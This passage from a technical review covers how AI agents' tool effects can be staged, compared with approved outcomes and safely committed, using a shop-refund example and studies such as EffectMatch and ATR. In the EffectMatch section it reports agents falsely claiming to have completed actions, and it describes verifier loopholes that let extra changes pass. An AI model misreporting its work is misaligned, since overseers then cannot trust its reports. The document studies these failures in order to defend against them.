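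Atomix also depends on correct labels and a correct orchestrator. Mohammadi and colleagues introduced errors on purpose and ran 200 trials of each:

| Error | Result in 200 trials |
|---|---|
| An adapter lists more resources than the tool uses | No violations, but more waiting |
| An adapter lists too few resources | 66 violations of the task's rules |
| An adapter gives an effect the wrong class | 17 irreversible effects leaked |
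| An adapter has no compensating action | 35 effects leaked, with an alert |
| The orchestrator advances a frontier too early | 200 commits in the wrong order |
| The orchestrator never advances a frontier | No wrong commits, but all 200 transactions blocked |

If programmers aren't sure which orders a tool might change, the adapter should therefore list all of them, and an effect of unknown type should wait in the outbox. This causes delays, but people will notice those, whereas a leaked email may go unnoticed.

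Cordon needs labels too, since someone must declare what each tool reads, changes and sends. It independently checks commands that change files by comparing the files before and after. Unlike Atomix, it has no frontiers for an orchestrator to advance, but its transaction manager must still assign every call to the right task, because a misassigned call would be missing from the combined check.

The tools themselves supply few of these labels. Trofimov and Novikov examined the descriptions of 98,291 tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software. The standard has four optional labels, including one for tools that may destroy data, but none for idempotency keys, whether a request can be staged, or how to compensate for it. Only 12.9% of the tools had a destructiveness label where it was meaningful, and 26.0% had no labels at all. The researchers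 read the descriptions without calling the tools, so some tools may support idempotency keys that their descriptions don't mention. For now, someone usually has to read each service's documentation and classify its effects by hand.

### A broader definition of a transaction

*Agentic Transaction* (August 2026) defines a transaction more broadly than Cordon or Atomix does. Its definition is a sequence of steps ⟨r₁, …, rₙ⟩, where each step rᵢ = (cᵢ, aᵢ, fᵢ) consists of the context given to the model, the action the agent takes and the feedback it receives.

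After an abort, Atomix can delete a queued email, but the agent's conversation may still contain the reply saying that the email was queued. If the agent continues from there, it may assume that the customer will hear from the shop. ACID-Agent, the system built to test the broader definition that includes the context, removes failed steps from the agent's memory and files. On one group of data-analysis tasks, its score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed steps stayed in both.

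ACID-Agent instead uses a small language model to estimate whether the evidence gathered so far makes the agent's decisions and code more likely, and it retries a step if the evidence makes too little difference. This may catch an unsupported conclusion in a data analysis, but it could miss a refund request that is well supported by the customer's email and still breaks the shop's refund policy. Cordon's check or a program added to Atomix could catch that request.

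ACID-Agent scored 74.6% on 104 data-analysis tasks, compared with 64.0% for Claude Code using the same model. These tests don't measure how well the system holds messages or payments. The definition allows for outside actions, but the evidence for keeping them in an outbox comes from systems such as Cordon and Atomix.

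## How is a staged result compared with what was approved?

Cordon checks held changes against a policy, which may allow many different results. EffectMatch, which Zhang and colleagues published in September 2026, is stricter. It requires the changes to exactly match a list that someone approved before the agent acted. In the paper's main example, a company approves one change to invoice 4711, from "pending" to "paid". The agent sends the right database command, and the database reports success. But a trigger also inserts a notification, which nobody approved.

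### What an approved call and a success reply leave open

A reviewer who reads the invoice command will find nothing wrong with it, because the trigger is in the database. Zhang and colleagues used 38 pairs of business tasks to show how this limits any check made before execution. In each pair, only one task had a hidden extra effect, but the information available beforehand was identical, so a reviewer had to give both the same answer. GPT-5.6 Sol, as the reviewer, allowed 8 pairs and withheld 30, which let 8 harmful executions through and blocked 30 harmless ones. A better model would still have made one error per pair, whereas inspecting the actual changes distinguished the two tasks in all 38 pairs.

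A success reply is weak evidence too. Command-line programs return a number when they finish, and 0 normally means success. *RECEIPT* (Yang, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested commands that prompt the user before acting, for example to confirm deleting a file. When the harness closed the program's input, so that no answer could arrive, 18 of 156 commands (11.5%) returned 0 without doing the requested action. Another 12 acted without the confirmation they normally require, including one that created a security key with an empty passphrase. The 11.5% doesn't apply to commands in general, because the study selected commands that prompt the user. But seven of the eight harnesses tested close the input when no terminal is attached.

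A tool can also do exactly what the agent requested and still leave the wrong data. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on 507 business tasks. Averaged across models, 10.3% of failures involved a change that succeeded but didn't meet the task's requirements, such as an update to the wrong record.

### Two lists and a boundary

EffectMatch compares two lists. The approved outcome, A, contains the lasting changes that the approving party accepts for one execution. The execution outcome, E, contains the lasting changes that the execution made. Both are multisets, which means that order doesn't matter but repeats do, so two identical notifications count as two changes. For the invoice, the lists are:

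A = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid}

E = {invoice 4711 status: pending → paid; insert notification for invoice 4711}

E is useful only if nothing is missing from it. A program that reads back only the invoice will find the status "paid" and report that E equals A, even if the execution also changed other data. Zhang and colleagues therefore require E to be complete within a declared boundary, which specifies the data that EffectMatch observes and the routes, such as triggers, by which one change can cause another. E is complete if it includes every change the execution made inside that boundary, in enough detail for the comparison, and if EffectMatch can attribute each change to this execution.

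An operator could make completeness trivial by drawing the boundary around the invoices table alone. To prevent this, EffectMatch must also establish that it either observes or blocks every route by which this execution could make a lasting change. There are then three possible verdicts:

| Verdict | Condition | Invoice 4711 |
|---|---|---|
| EXACT | E is complete and E = A | The records cover both tables and show only the status change |
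| DIVERGED | E is complete and E ≠ A | The records cover both tables and also show the notification |
| INDETERMINATE | EffectMatch can't establish that E is complete | The records for the notifications table are missing |

DIVERGED also covers a missing change or a wrong value, such as an invoice marked "cancelled". An incomplete list that already shows an unapproved notification is INDETERMINATE by these definitions, because the other two verdicts require a complete list. This matters little before a commit, since EffectMatch rejects the result either way.

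*Verified Tool Calls Improve LLM Agent Reliability Under Non-Atomic Failures* (2026) also uses three results (True, False and Unknown), but it checks whether the intended effect has happened. This check could return True with or without the notification, because invoice 4711 is paid in both cases.

### Why the agent supplies neither list

Suppose again that the refund agent types order 5217 instead of 5127. If EffectMatch derived A from the agent's own call, A would contain a refund for order 5217. E would match A, and the verdict would be EXACT even though the refund was for the wrong customer.

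If the agent supplied E, it would leave out changes it didn't know about, such as the trigger's notification, and it might include changes that never happened. Advani (2026), in *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure*, examined 1,730 failed runs from τ²-bench, a successor to τ-bench. In 616 of them (35.6%), the agent claimed to have completed an action that it hadn't, according to the benchmark's records. On AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated everyday apps, agents reported success in 75.8% of the failed runs in which they reported an outcome. The AppWorld runs used older models such as GPT-4o, so current agents may do better.

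Having a second model read the trace doesn't reliably distinguish false successes from real ones. Advani tested five models as judges on τ²-bench, with several sets of instructions, and none scored above 0.65 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The judges tended to accept a confident closing message as evidence that the task was done.

EffectMatch therefore takes A from the task's owner or the application, and the records for E from a trusted interface to the database. It then compares A with E and saves the decision.

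### From approval to saved decision

For a PostgreSQL database, the procedure has five steps.

1. Tie the approval to one execution. EffectMatch links A to its source, the current state of the task, the version of the plan and an expiry time. If the company blocklists the invoice's vendor after approving the payment, the approval lapses even though the command is the same. EffectMatch marks the approval as used before the first change, so a retry or a competing worker can't use it again. It stays used if the system then crashes.

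2. Certify the routes. EffectMatch reads the database's live configuration to find out where the agent's account could make lasting changes. Triggers on the registered tables record every write, including those made by other triggers, and the surrounding system blocks network access. If EffectMatch finds a route that it can neither observe nor block, such as an unregistered function, it refuses to run the command.

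3. Run the command in a held-open transaction and collect the records. For invoice 4711, they show the status change and the inserted notification.

4. Compare E with A. Here they differ, so EffectMatch rolls back both changes and the invoice remains "pending". If they matched, it would issue a permit for that particular transaction, check the configuration again and commit.

5. Save the decision before releasing dependent work. A program that reconciles the company's accounts must first read this record, and it may continue only if the record confirms an EXACT result. A rejection, a DIVERGED or INDETERMINATE verdict, or a missing record stops it.

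The last rule can block correct work. If the system crashes after committing the payment status but before saving the decision, the invoice is correct but the reconciliation can't start. Zhang and colleagues stopped the process at the equivalent point in 90 runs of business tasks. In all 90, the data was correct but no dependent work continued. The tested version didn't settle such cases automatically, so an operator needs a way to do so.

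The certificate in the second step also depends on the people who run the database, who must register the functions and triggers correctly and leave permissions unchanged while the command runs. EffectMatch repeats its check before commit, but it doesn't analyse arbitrary function code for hidden routes.

### When the service cannot hold a change

The invoice is easy to protect because the database can hold the change during the comparison. Zhang and colleagues divide services, which they call backends, into three classes:

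| Class | What EffectMatch controls | When it compares E with A | What happens after a mismatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| PROMOTABLE | A held version that it can commit or discard | Before the change is lasting | It discards the change |
| MEDIATED | The only route to the service, with requests built from A and protection against duplicates | After sending the request | The effect remains, but dependent work stops |
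| OPAQUE | Only the requests that pass through its adapter | Afterwards, using whatever evidence is available | The effect remains, but dependent work stops |

In the MEDIATED class, the agent can't add an unapproved field to a payment request, because EffectMatch writes the request itself. But the payment provider might do something extra when it receives the request. EffectMatch would detect this only afterwards, and any attempt to reverse it would need a new approval.

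If the provider's reply is lost and EffectMatch can't determine what happened, the verdict is INDETERMINATE. Looking up the payment may not be enough, because a delayed request can still take effect after the lookup, as in Li's tests, and some services don't support lookups.

Zhang and colleagues tested a system that changed an issue (an entry describing a bug or task) on GitHub, a website for managing code, then read back the issue's title, text, state, labels and assignees. The system let work continue in all 40 runs where these fields matched. It stopped all 40 where the researchers had separately changed the title, and all 40 where it couldn't read the issue. Reading these fields can't rule out changes elsewhere or show who changed the title, so the researchers present it as a check of the current fields, not as a complete account of the execution.

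### Twelve tasks with independent approvals

The business tests use tasks from STATE-Bench, a Microsoft benchmark. *Introducing STATE-Bench* (2026) describes 450 tasks in shopping, travel and customer support, each with its own database and a simulated customer.

For twelve of these tasks, Zhang and colleagues worked out A before execution from the customer's request, the initial data and the business rules. In one task, a customer wants to cancel whatever can still be cancelled on order ORD-7281. The phone has arrived, but its case hasn't shipped. A contains four changes: the case becomes "cancelled", its refund amount becomes 35, its refund method becomes "split", and the order becomes "partially cancelled". Nothing about the phone may change.

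The researchers replayed the correct tool calls but omitted a write, repeated a write, altered a value (the refund for the case became 36), or changed an unrelated field. Repeating a write produced a wrong result in only three of the twelve tasks, while each of the other faults did so in all twelve. The researchers ran each of these 39 combinations of task and fault three times, which gave 117 wrong results. EffectMatch rejected all 117 and committed all 36 runs in which no fault was introduced.

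They also tested a simpler rule that discards the changes if any tool reports an error. It committed all 117 wrong results and discarded 12 runs in which a repeated call had left the data correct.

In a separate test of three PostgreSQL tasks, EffectMatch rejected all 27 results with a hidden extra write, a missing row or an altered value. AgentSpec, a system that applies rules to an agent's calls, let all 27 through because the commands hadn't changed, but it stopped all nine unapproved writes that were visible in the command.

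If A is correct and E is complete, any sound comparison should catch these faults, so the perfect scores mainly confirm that EffectMatch was built correctly. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that an ordinary check inside the transaction could also reject the extra write, given the same two lists. The more informative result is that error messages performed so badly as a substitute.

### The wider test on 206 tasks

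For 206 STATE-Bench tasks, the researchers didn't work out A from the request. They ran each task correctly once and saved the result as the reference. They then ran each version of each task three times, for 618 runs per cell:

| Test | No check | Discard on tool error | EffectMatch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fault: correct final data | 618 | 597 | 618 |
| Omitted write: wrong results committed | 354 | 138 | 0 |
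| Repeated write: wrong results committed | 138 | 138 | 0 |

Some omissions and repeats did not change the final data, and EffectMatch correctly allowed them. The error rule lost 21 correct results because the recorded run had hit an error and then recovered.

This test covers many more tasks than the first, but it is weaker evidence that EffectMatch would work in practice, because a company doesn't have a saved copy of the right answer before the agent starts. The test shows that EffectMatch can enforce an answer it is given. The runs also replayed fixed calls, so three runs of a task aren't three independent tests of an agent.

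A smaller trial used live agents on six tasks. All 108 runs, half of them with EffectMatch, reached the approved result, so EffectMatch had no real agent mistakes to catch. In three of the 54 runs with EffectMatch, the result was correct but never saved, because the agent didn't call the tool that finishes a task. After the researchers made the harness trigger the final check automatically, all three reruns succeeded.

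### Removing one safeguard at a time

Zhang and colleagues also removed six safeguards one at a time and, for each, introduced a fault it was supposed to stop. In every test, the fault succeeded in all 20 runs without the safeguard and in none of the 20 runs with the complete system.

| Safeguard removed | What then happened |
|---|---|
| Complete observation | An extra write was missing from E and the system committed it |
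| Check on who supplied A | The system accepted an approval from an untrusted source |
| One-use approval | A reused approval produced a second outside effect |
| Saved decision | Dependent work ran after an earlier mismatch |
| Link between the permit and the checked result | The system checked a "paid" invoice but committed a "cancelled" one |
| New check of the routes before commit | The system committed after a permission had changed |

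In the second test, the changes matched the list, so they would have passed even a perfect comparison. The fifth test shows why a permit must apply to one specific result. Otherwise, a program could get approval for a good version and then commit a different one. Because the researchers designed each fault to exploit the missing safeguard, the tests show that the safeguards serve different purposes, but not how often a company would need each one.

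### What the comparison costs

Across 18 STATE-Bench tasks, EffectMatch added about 1.08 milliseconds to the typical run. This made the run 4.35 times as long, because the simulated tools took less than a millisecond. These timings exclude the model and any remote service.

Certifying the routes in PostgreSQL adds more time. It raised the median for an operation with five changes from 13.29 to 29.13 milliseconds, largely because EffectMatch opens a new connection for each of its two checks. Comparing two lists of 500 changes took 2.92 milliseconds. These delays would be negligible for an agent that waits several seconds for its model.

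Locks could be a bigger problem because EffectMatch locks every registered table before it reads the initial data and keeps the locks until it commits or rolls back. In the three PostgreSQL tasks, it locked 11 to 13 tables, including some that the task had no reason to change. These locks have to stop other programs from writing to the tables to keep the comparison valid. A shop that used this method for one refund could therefore delay unrelated orders, and the timings don't measure that delay.

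### Who writes the approved list

Zhang and colleagues wrote the rules for the independent approvals by hand, and even instructions that looked clear required judgment. One database task gives detailed steps that would leave nine employees, but its last sentence says there should be ten. They followed the detailed steps, so EffectMatch would have rejected an agent that reasonably followed the last sentence.

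That task was one of only three they implemented from a set of 21. Ten of the others needed further setup or business rules, and five asked the agent to create things such as functions, triggers or permissions, which the comparison didn't cover. For the twelve business tasks, they chose requests whose correct result they could determine in advance. The tests are therefore weak evidence of how well a company could write A for its less orderly work.

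For order ORD-7281, the approval code selects the item, calculates the refund and determines every new status, so it could make the changes itself without an agent. For routine cancellations, that may well be the better design, with a model used only to work out what the customer wants. The result would still need checking, because the trigger on invoice 4711 inserts its notification whether an agent or a program sends the command.

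A company could instead have a second model write A from the customer's request. Zhang and colleagues didn't test this. If the second model misread the request the same way the agent did, E would match A and EffectMatch would commit the wrong result.

### How detailed the comparison must be

An EXACT verdict covers only the details that the lists record. EffectMatch's simplest format records the type of write, the table and the number of writes. In that format, changing invoice 4711 to "cancelled" looks the same as changing it to "paid", because each is one update to the invoices table. Two imports of 200 customers also look the same, even if one contains a misspelled name. A format that includes values catches both errors, so payments and refunds should use one.

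The company must also choose whether to compare every write or only the net change. If an agent changes a status and then changes it back, the first method lists two writes and the second lists none. Inside a held transaction, usually only the net change matters, because nobody else saw the intermediate status. For a live payment, the net change isn't enough. Li counts a double charge as a duplicate even if the agent later refunds it, since the customer was still charged twice.

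In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) found that even purpose-built checks can miss extra changes. In one AppWorld task, the agent must request money from each coworker who hasn't paid for a dinner. The correct run sends three requests. When Abrich repeated the last one, the checker still passed the run, because it matched requests by recipient and didn't count them. Adding a count fixed this. Across the two kinds of task with this fault, the corrected checks rejected all six runs with duplicates and passed all six correct runs.

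WorkArena, a benchmark of office tasks in a web browser, had a different fault. A script on the page recorded whether the agent had filled in a field it shouldn't have, but submitting the form loaded a new page and erased the record. When the checker ran only after submission, it passed all 36 runs in which an extra field had been filled in. Abrich designed these edits after reading the checkers' code, so the counts don't estimate how often agents exploit such gaps. They do support keeping the evidence for E where the agent's actions can't erase it.

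More detail about the changes still doesn't reveal where a value came from, which is why Cordon's lineage checks cover a different risk.

### When more than one result is right

Suppose a customer asks the shop to deliver order 5127 at any time on Tuesday, and slots are free at 10:00 and 14:00. If A specifies 10:00 and the agent books 14:00, the verdict is DIVERGED even though the customer would be satisfied.

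EffectMatch can ignore differences that don't matter to the business. In the live shopping tasks, the system gave each new item in a cart an arbitrary ID, so the researchers decided beforehand to accept different IDs and a different order of items. They still required the right products, quantities and prices. Without this allowance, one correct run would have failed the comparison. But a delivery time is a real choice, so EffectMatch can't ignore differences in it the same way.

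*Agent-Diff* (Pysklo, Zhuravel and Watson, 2026) checks the result against a set of conditions instead of one exact expected result. For the delivery, the conditions could require exactly one new booking, for order 5127, on Tuesday, so either slot would pass. Agent-Diff also requires every change to be covered by a condition, except changes to fields that the task's author chose to ignore, such as the time of the last update. An unexpected notification would therefore fail. The danger is that a condition may be omitted. If none specifies the address, a booking to the wrong address would pass.

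Some benchmarks avoid part of the problem by leaving out unclear requests, which a real customer service agent can't do. Li and colleagues, for example, accept different sequences of tool calls that lead to a correct result, but they removed tasks with ambiguous goals.

A shop could keep EffectMatch's exact comparison for the delivery by settling the time before A is written. The agent would propose 14:00, and the shop's software would check that the slot is free and that the customer's request allows it. The software would then write A with that time, and the agent would make the booking. The agent would influence A, but it couldn't approve its own proposal.

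## Can a staged result become out of date before it is committed?

After the shop's software confirms that the 14:00 delivery slot is free, another customer may book it before the agent does. The agent then acts on a fact that is no longer true. Security researchers call this a time-of-check to time-of-use race, in which a system checks a condition and acts on it after it has changed. The same race can occur in staging because the staged run reads the data at the start, and the commit applies the result later, when the data may have changed.

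In *Mind the Gap*, Lilienthal and Hong (2025) examined 66 AgentDojo tasks that need at least two tool calls. They judged that 56 contained a possible race, in which a later call assumes that something an earlier call read hasn't changed. This count doesn't measure how often such races cause failures. In the tasks that used the chat program Slack, the gap between the two calls averaged 1.70 seconds. Fusing the calls into one tool cut it to 0.07 seconds, because the model no longer had to interpret the first reply before making the second call. Rewriting the prompts to discourage risky plans only reduced the number of vulnerable plans from 55 to 53.

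The race can even occur within one step. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) studies web pages that change after an agent chooses what to click but before it clicks. According to *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026), researchers have found this race across ten open-source browser agents. These gaps last seconds at most, but a staged refund may wait hours for a reviewer.

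### Locks, versions and conditions

*From Version Conflicts to Decision Conflicts* (Lyu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) gives an example similar to the shop's. An agent finds that an £80 order arrived defective and has not been refunded. The agent is allowed to refund up to £100, so it proposes the refund and waits for approval. While it waits, someone changes the data.

One remedy is to keep everything the agent read locked until the commit. Then nothing can go out of date, but other programs have to wait, and the shop can't lock records in another company's system. Lyu and colleagues consider one long transaction neither practical nor sufficient for an agent that draws on several databases, services and documents.

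A version check catches out-of-date results without making anyone wait. Each record has a version number that increases with every change, and the system commits only if the numbers still match those the agent read. Atomix uses this check to abort transactions that relied on an old version. BranchFS uses a cruder form, in which the first commit wins.

The third remedy is to write down the conditions that made the action acceptable and test them again at commit. ATR, the system Lyu and colleagues built, works this way. The table compares it with a version check that sends the agent back to plan again after any change:

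| Change while the refund waits | Is the refund still justified? | Version check | ATR |
|---|---|---|---|
| The customer's display name changes | Yes | Plans again | Updates the name and continues |
| The refund limit falls to £90 | Yes | Plans again | Continues |
| Someone corrects the record to show no defect | No | Plans again | Plans again |
| The refund limit falls to £50 | No | Plans again | Blocks the refund |
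| Another worker issues the refund | No | Plans again | Blocks the refund |

Across 210,000 runs of 15 such cases, ATR released no invalid actions and kept all 84,000 actions that were still valid. The version check also released no invalid actions, but it discarded all 84,000 valid ones. The researchers wrote both the conditions and the correct answers, so ATR's perfect score mainly confirms that it follows its rules.

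### An audit note and a failed validation

In *Stale Does Not Mean Unsafe*, Zheng, Long and colleagues (2026) measured how much safe work a version check wastes, using pairs of harmful and harmless changes. In one example, an agent is preparing to promote a data snapshot, a saved copy of a dataset, so that other programs start using it. The agent reads that the snapshot has passed validation, nobody has promoted it yet, policy allows promotion, and the record is at version 1. Promotion is safe if the first three facts still hold and the data is intact.

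The researchers compared three guards that run at commit. The global guard blocks the action if anything has changed, the version guard blocks it if the record's version has increased, and the condition guard rechecks the safety conditions.

| Change before the promotion | Version | Still safe? | Global guard | Version guard | Condition guard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The snapshot fails validation | 2 | No | Blocks | Blocks | Blocks |
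| An audit note raises the audit counter | 2 | Yes | Blocks | Blocks | Allows |
| A status note adds that no earlier promotion took effect | 1 | Yes | Blocks | Allows | Allows |

The failed validation and the audit note both raise the version from 1 to 2, so the number alone can't distinguish them.

The full test covered 16 kinds of infrastructure task, such as restarting a failed job, deleting an unused file or granting someone access. The researchers simulated five faults, including out-of-date reads and changes by another user, and gave each fault a harmful and a harmless form. A language model proposed each action once, and the researchers replayed the same proposal under every guard. Each model faced 480 harmful changes, 480 harmless ones and 192 cases with no change. Two of the three main models, Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B, never declined to act, and they had the same results:

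| Guard | Unsafe actions that remained, out of 480 | Safe actions preserved, out of 672 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 480 | 672 (100%) |
| Global | 0 | 192 (29%) |
| Version | 0 | 288 (43%) |
| Condition | 0 | 672 (100%) |

The condition guard was almost bound to score well, because it tested the same rule that the researchers used to score the results. The 43% isn't a forecast, since the researchers chose the mix of changes. The result still shows that a version guard gets its safety by refusing most of the safe actions whose records have changed, so it refuses more safe actions when harmless changes are more frequent. Such changes could be very frequent in a busy shop where staff add notes to orders all day.

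The models judged the danger poorly, since a model can't infer from an old reading that the world has since changed. Telling Qwen3-4B and Gemma4-8B to consider whether information was out of date left their unsafe rate unchanged at 41.7%. Without a guard, a larger model with 27 billion parameters acted unsafely in 38.5% of cases, and one with 31 billion did so in 41.7%.

The guards add little time to a write. When nothing had changed, the median write took 0.18 milliseconds without a guard, 0.20 with the condition guard and 0.21 with the version guard. A transaction that locked the row took 0.32 milliseconds. Locking blocked none of the 1,600 actions that faced a harmful change, and none became unsafe, apparently because the competing change had to wait. But those locks lasted less than a millisecond, and a person's review takes far longer.

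### Checking and writing in one step

A check helps only if nothing can change between the check and the write. Zheng and colleagues also tested a harness that checked the conditions first and then sent the write separately. When they placed a harmful change between the two steps, all 1,600 unsafe actions went through, as many as with no check.

For the shop's refund, the safe approach is a single database command that changes order 5127 to "refund pending" only if its status is still "paid". If another worker has already refunded the order, the command changes no rows, so the harness does not send the payment.

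An out-of-date result is harder to catch when a condition depends on a record outside the order. Lyu and colleagues tested a case where the refund policy changed after ATR's check but before the commit. A commit that compared only the order's version allowed the refund in all 100 repetitions, because the order itself hadn't changed. When the commit also compared the policy's version, it rejected the refund all 100 times. The repetitions all followed one scheduled sequence, so they show that the fault can happen but not how common it is.

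If the policy is in a separate service, the order database may be unable to check both versions at once. The policy service could then reserve the limit, which guarantees that it won't be lowered for the next few seconds. Without such a guarantee, Lyu and colleagues advise blocking an irreversible action.

### Conditions that leave something out

Whoever writes the conditions may forget one. Zheng and colleagues tested the effect of missing conditions by deleting them from their guard. Without the policy condition, 8.3% of Qwen3-4B's proposals led to unsafe actions, compared with 6.8% without the condition on the resource's status and 4.2% without the duplicate check. Removing the data integrity check led to no additional unsafe actions, but only because the duplicate check caught the same cases.

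None of these deletions made the guard block a safe action, so an operator would have no sign that a condition was missing. A version guard instead fails by blocking safe actions, which people notice and complain about. It also catches harmful changes that nobody thought to write a condition for, provided they alter a record whose version it checks.

A harness can therefore use both version checks and condition checks. If the versions match, it commits. If they don't, it tests the conditions, and for an expensive or irreversible action it also shows a person what changed. This avoids delaying routine work, while the most important actions don't depend entirely on the list of conditions.

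Whether an agent retries a blocked action also depends on the message it receives from the harness. When the version guard blocked an action and the agent received an ordinary fresh reading, it retried in 44.2% of cases, and 31.9% of those retries were unsafe. The fresh reading could have the same gap as the first one. In a further test that included changes that were slow to become visible, agents retried in 81.9% of cases after a version block, in 8.8% after a notice that a safety condition had failed, and in 1.9% when the notice named the condition.

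### TomasuLLM's four checks

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) stages work to reduce the time a coding agent spends waiting for its tests and compilers to run. It uses a smaller model to guess the agent's next tool calls and runs them early in copy-on-write sandboxes. If the agent then makes one of those calls, the result may already be available.

That result may also be out of date, because the agent could have edited a file since the early run. TomasuLLM therefore reuses result i only if it passes four checks:

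V_reuse(i) = V_act ∧ V_dep ∧ V_record ∧ V_effect

1. Action (V_act). The call that ran must be the one the agent now wants, with the same arguments and working directory.

2. Dependencies (V_dep). Every file the call read must be unchanged, and every file it looked for and didn't find must still be missing.

3. Observation (V_record). The saved reply must be intact and contain only details that another run would reproduce. For a software test, TomasuLLM keeps the list of failed tests but drops the running time.

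4. Effects (V_effect). The changes the call made must still fit the current files and produce the recorded result.

In one recorded session, TomasuLLM checked the syntax of the file logic.js before the agent asked for the check. The agent then edited the file, so the early result failed the dependency check. TomasuLLM discarded the result and ran the syntax check again.

The method assumes that tools are deterministic, meaning that a tool's reply and effects depend only on what it reads. Under that assumption, if everything a tool read is unchanged, running it again would give the same result. TomasuLLM doesn't check whether an edit affects the result. This is sensible for a syntax check, which takes only time to repeat. A refund that has to go back to a reviewer takes more effort, so testing its conditions is worth the extra work.

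A staged result can depend on running programs as well as files. For example, a test of the shop's website depends on the code that the running site has loaded, which may be older than the code on disk. TomasuLLM records the loaded version of each shared program and delays any test that needs a restart until the restart has happened.

With TomasuLLM, the agent worked 1.31 times as fast on 100 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems, and 1.35 times as fast on 28 tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. On 18 much longer tasks, it reached the same point 1.27 times as fast. The agent solved 41.7% of the SWE-bench tasks with or without TomasuLLM. TomasuLLM used 56% more processor time in the sandboxes, and only 42% of the early runs passed the checks.

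An audit of 4,010 validation records found no result that TomasuLLM had wrongly accepted, which puts the error rate below 0.075% with 95% confidence. The researchers also introduced 20 hidden dependencies. The dependency check detected ten and the observation check detected three. TomasuLLM held another three until a restart and did not run the other four early. This is good evidence for file-based coding work, although the researchers chose the 20 dependencies and knew what the checks could detect.

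### A dependency nobody recorded

Suppose the shop accepts returns for 30 days, and the agent runs a script that checks whether an order still qualifies. The script reads the order and the computer's clock. At 23:50 on the thirtieth day, it returns "eligible". The harness commits the refund at 00:10, when the order no longer qualifies. If the harness recorded versions only for the files and rows the script read, its version check will find no changes and it will accept the old answer, because the check doesn't cover the clock.

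Lyu and colleagues measured the effect of such omissions by randomly deleting the only recorded link between a crucial fact and the action. ATR wrongly allowed 0.95% of the unsafe actions when they deleted 1% of the links, 5.05% when they deleted 5%, and 9.97% when they deleted 10%. Nearly every missing link let an unsafe action through, because no later check made up for it.

TomasuLLM runs a call early only if it can record everything that might affect the result, including any time, random number or folder listing it depends on. Otherwise, the call waits its turn. TomasuLLM can trace the files used by a command and by the programs that command starts, but not a remote service or the inside of an external database. Someone still has to recognise that the returns script depends on the clock, because the word "eligible" doesn't include a date.

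A model's decision is harder to trace than a script's because anything in the model's context may have influenced it. ATR can link the decision to every input the model received. This covers every recorded input but causes more repeat checks, and ATR still can't supply a condition that nobody wrote.

### Longer review and older data

A longer review gives the reviewer a better chance of finding a mistake, but it also gives the data more time to change. Zheng and colleagues measured this effect with 16 programs making changes while an agent waited to act. Without a guard, 7.5% of actions were unsafe after a 0.05-second wait and 49.5% after a 0.3-second wait. The condition guard allowed no unsafe actions at either delay, but it left more tasks unfinished at the longer one, where the share completed safely fell from 96.5% to 49.0%.

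An order in a shop changes far less often than that. Suppose there is a 2% chance each hour that something invalidates a refund. A one-minute check would leave about one refund in 3,000 out of date, while an eight-hour wait would affect about one in seven. If the harness tests the conditions at commit, it sends those refunds back for another review instead of issuing them wrongly, and the shop needs about 1.2 reviews per refund on average. That is a reasonable amount of extra work for a careful review. If half the refunds went out of date while they waited, the shop would need an average of two reviews per refund, and a faster review would probably be better.

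The final check tests only the conditions that were recorded. A reviewer may approve a refund partly because the customer has never asked for one before, but the customer may have asked for three by the time the refund is committed. The harness should therefore save the reviewer's reasons as conditions where it can. It should also give the approval an expiry time, as EffectMatch does with its one-use approvals.

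The shop can also prevent some conflicts. If the harness marks order 5127 "refund pending" before the review, and every other refund program refuses orders with that mark, nobody can issue a second refund during the review. Unlike a lock, the mark doesn't hold up the warehouse. It needs an expiry time too, or an abandoned review would block the customer's refund indefinitely.

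## Which effects cannot be staged, and how far can they be repaired?

A harness can hold almost any request in an outbox, but it can preview the results of only some requests. When the refund agent updates order 5127 in an open transaction, the harness can read the actual result before anyone else can. If the agent queues an email asking the customer which lamp arrived broken, the harness can check the wording but has to send the email to get the customer's answer.

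A task that depends on such an answer can't be staged from start to finish, so at some point the harness has to release an effect it can't take back. If the task later fails, the harness can only offset that effect with another one.

### The output commit problem

Irreversible effects were a problem before AI agents existed. Many long-running programs save their state at intervals so that they can resume from the last saved state after a crash. But this doesn't roll back the people and machines that have already received a program's output. In *A Survey of Rollback-Recovery Protocols in Message-Passing Systems*, Elnozahy, Alvisi and colleagues give the example of a printer, which can't unprint a character. Gray called such outputs real actions. Before sending one, a program must ensure it can recover the state that led to it, whatever fails afterwards. This is known as the output commit problem.

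In *Exploring Failure Transparency and the Limits of Generic Recovery*, Lowell, Chandra and Chen (2000) describe a program that flips a coin and prints the result. The program prints "heads", crashes before saving anything, restarts, flips again and prints "tails". Either output alone would be correct, but a correct run would never print both. Language models carry the same risk because they may give a different answer after a restart. Suppose the refund agent decides to refund $80 and emails the amount to the customer, but the harness crashes before saving the decision. After the restart, the agent might settle on $60 and send a second email. To prevent this, the harness has to save every unpredictable result that led to an output before releasing that output.

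If the agent needs an answer from the customer, the harness has to split the refund into two transactions:

1. The agent reads the order and drafts the question. The harness checks the draft, saves it together with the agent's progress, and sends it.

2. The harness waits with no transaction open, so it holds no locks. When the answer arrives, the harness saves it before the agent reads it, because the customer may not want to answer twice.

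3. The agent opens a new transaction, rereads the order and stages the refund. The harness checks the refund and then commits or aborts it.

Aborting the refund doesn't unsend the question, so the first transaction should contain only what the question needs. If it also marked the order "refund pending" and the refund were then aborted, the harness would have to remove the mark with a separate change.

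Splitting a task also weakens a whole-task check like Cordon's, because the harness has to approve the question before the agent has planned the refund. The harness can recover some of the lost protection by including everything already sent in the later check.

Early commits also preserve mistakes. Lowell and colleagues found that for more than 90% of application faults, saving enough state to keep the output consistent also saved state that would make the program fail again. They tested conventional programs, so the figure doesn't apply to agents, but an agent can make the same kind of error. If it misreads an order before asking a question, the saved progress contains the misreading, which is a good reason to have it reread the order afterwards.

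### Messages, payments, queries and physical actions

The harness can hold a message indefinitely before sending it. The "undo send" button in some email programs works by delaying the message for a few seconds. After the message arrives, a correction can change what the recipient believes, but not what they did in the meantime. If the agent wrongly promised a refund, the customer may already have spent the money.

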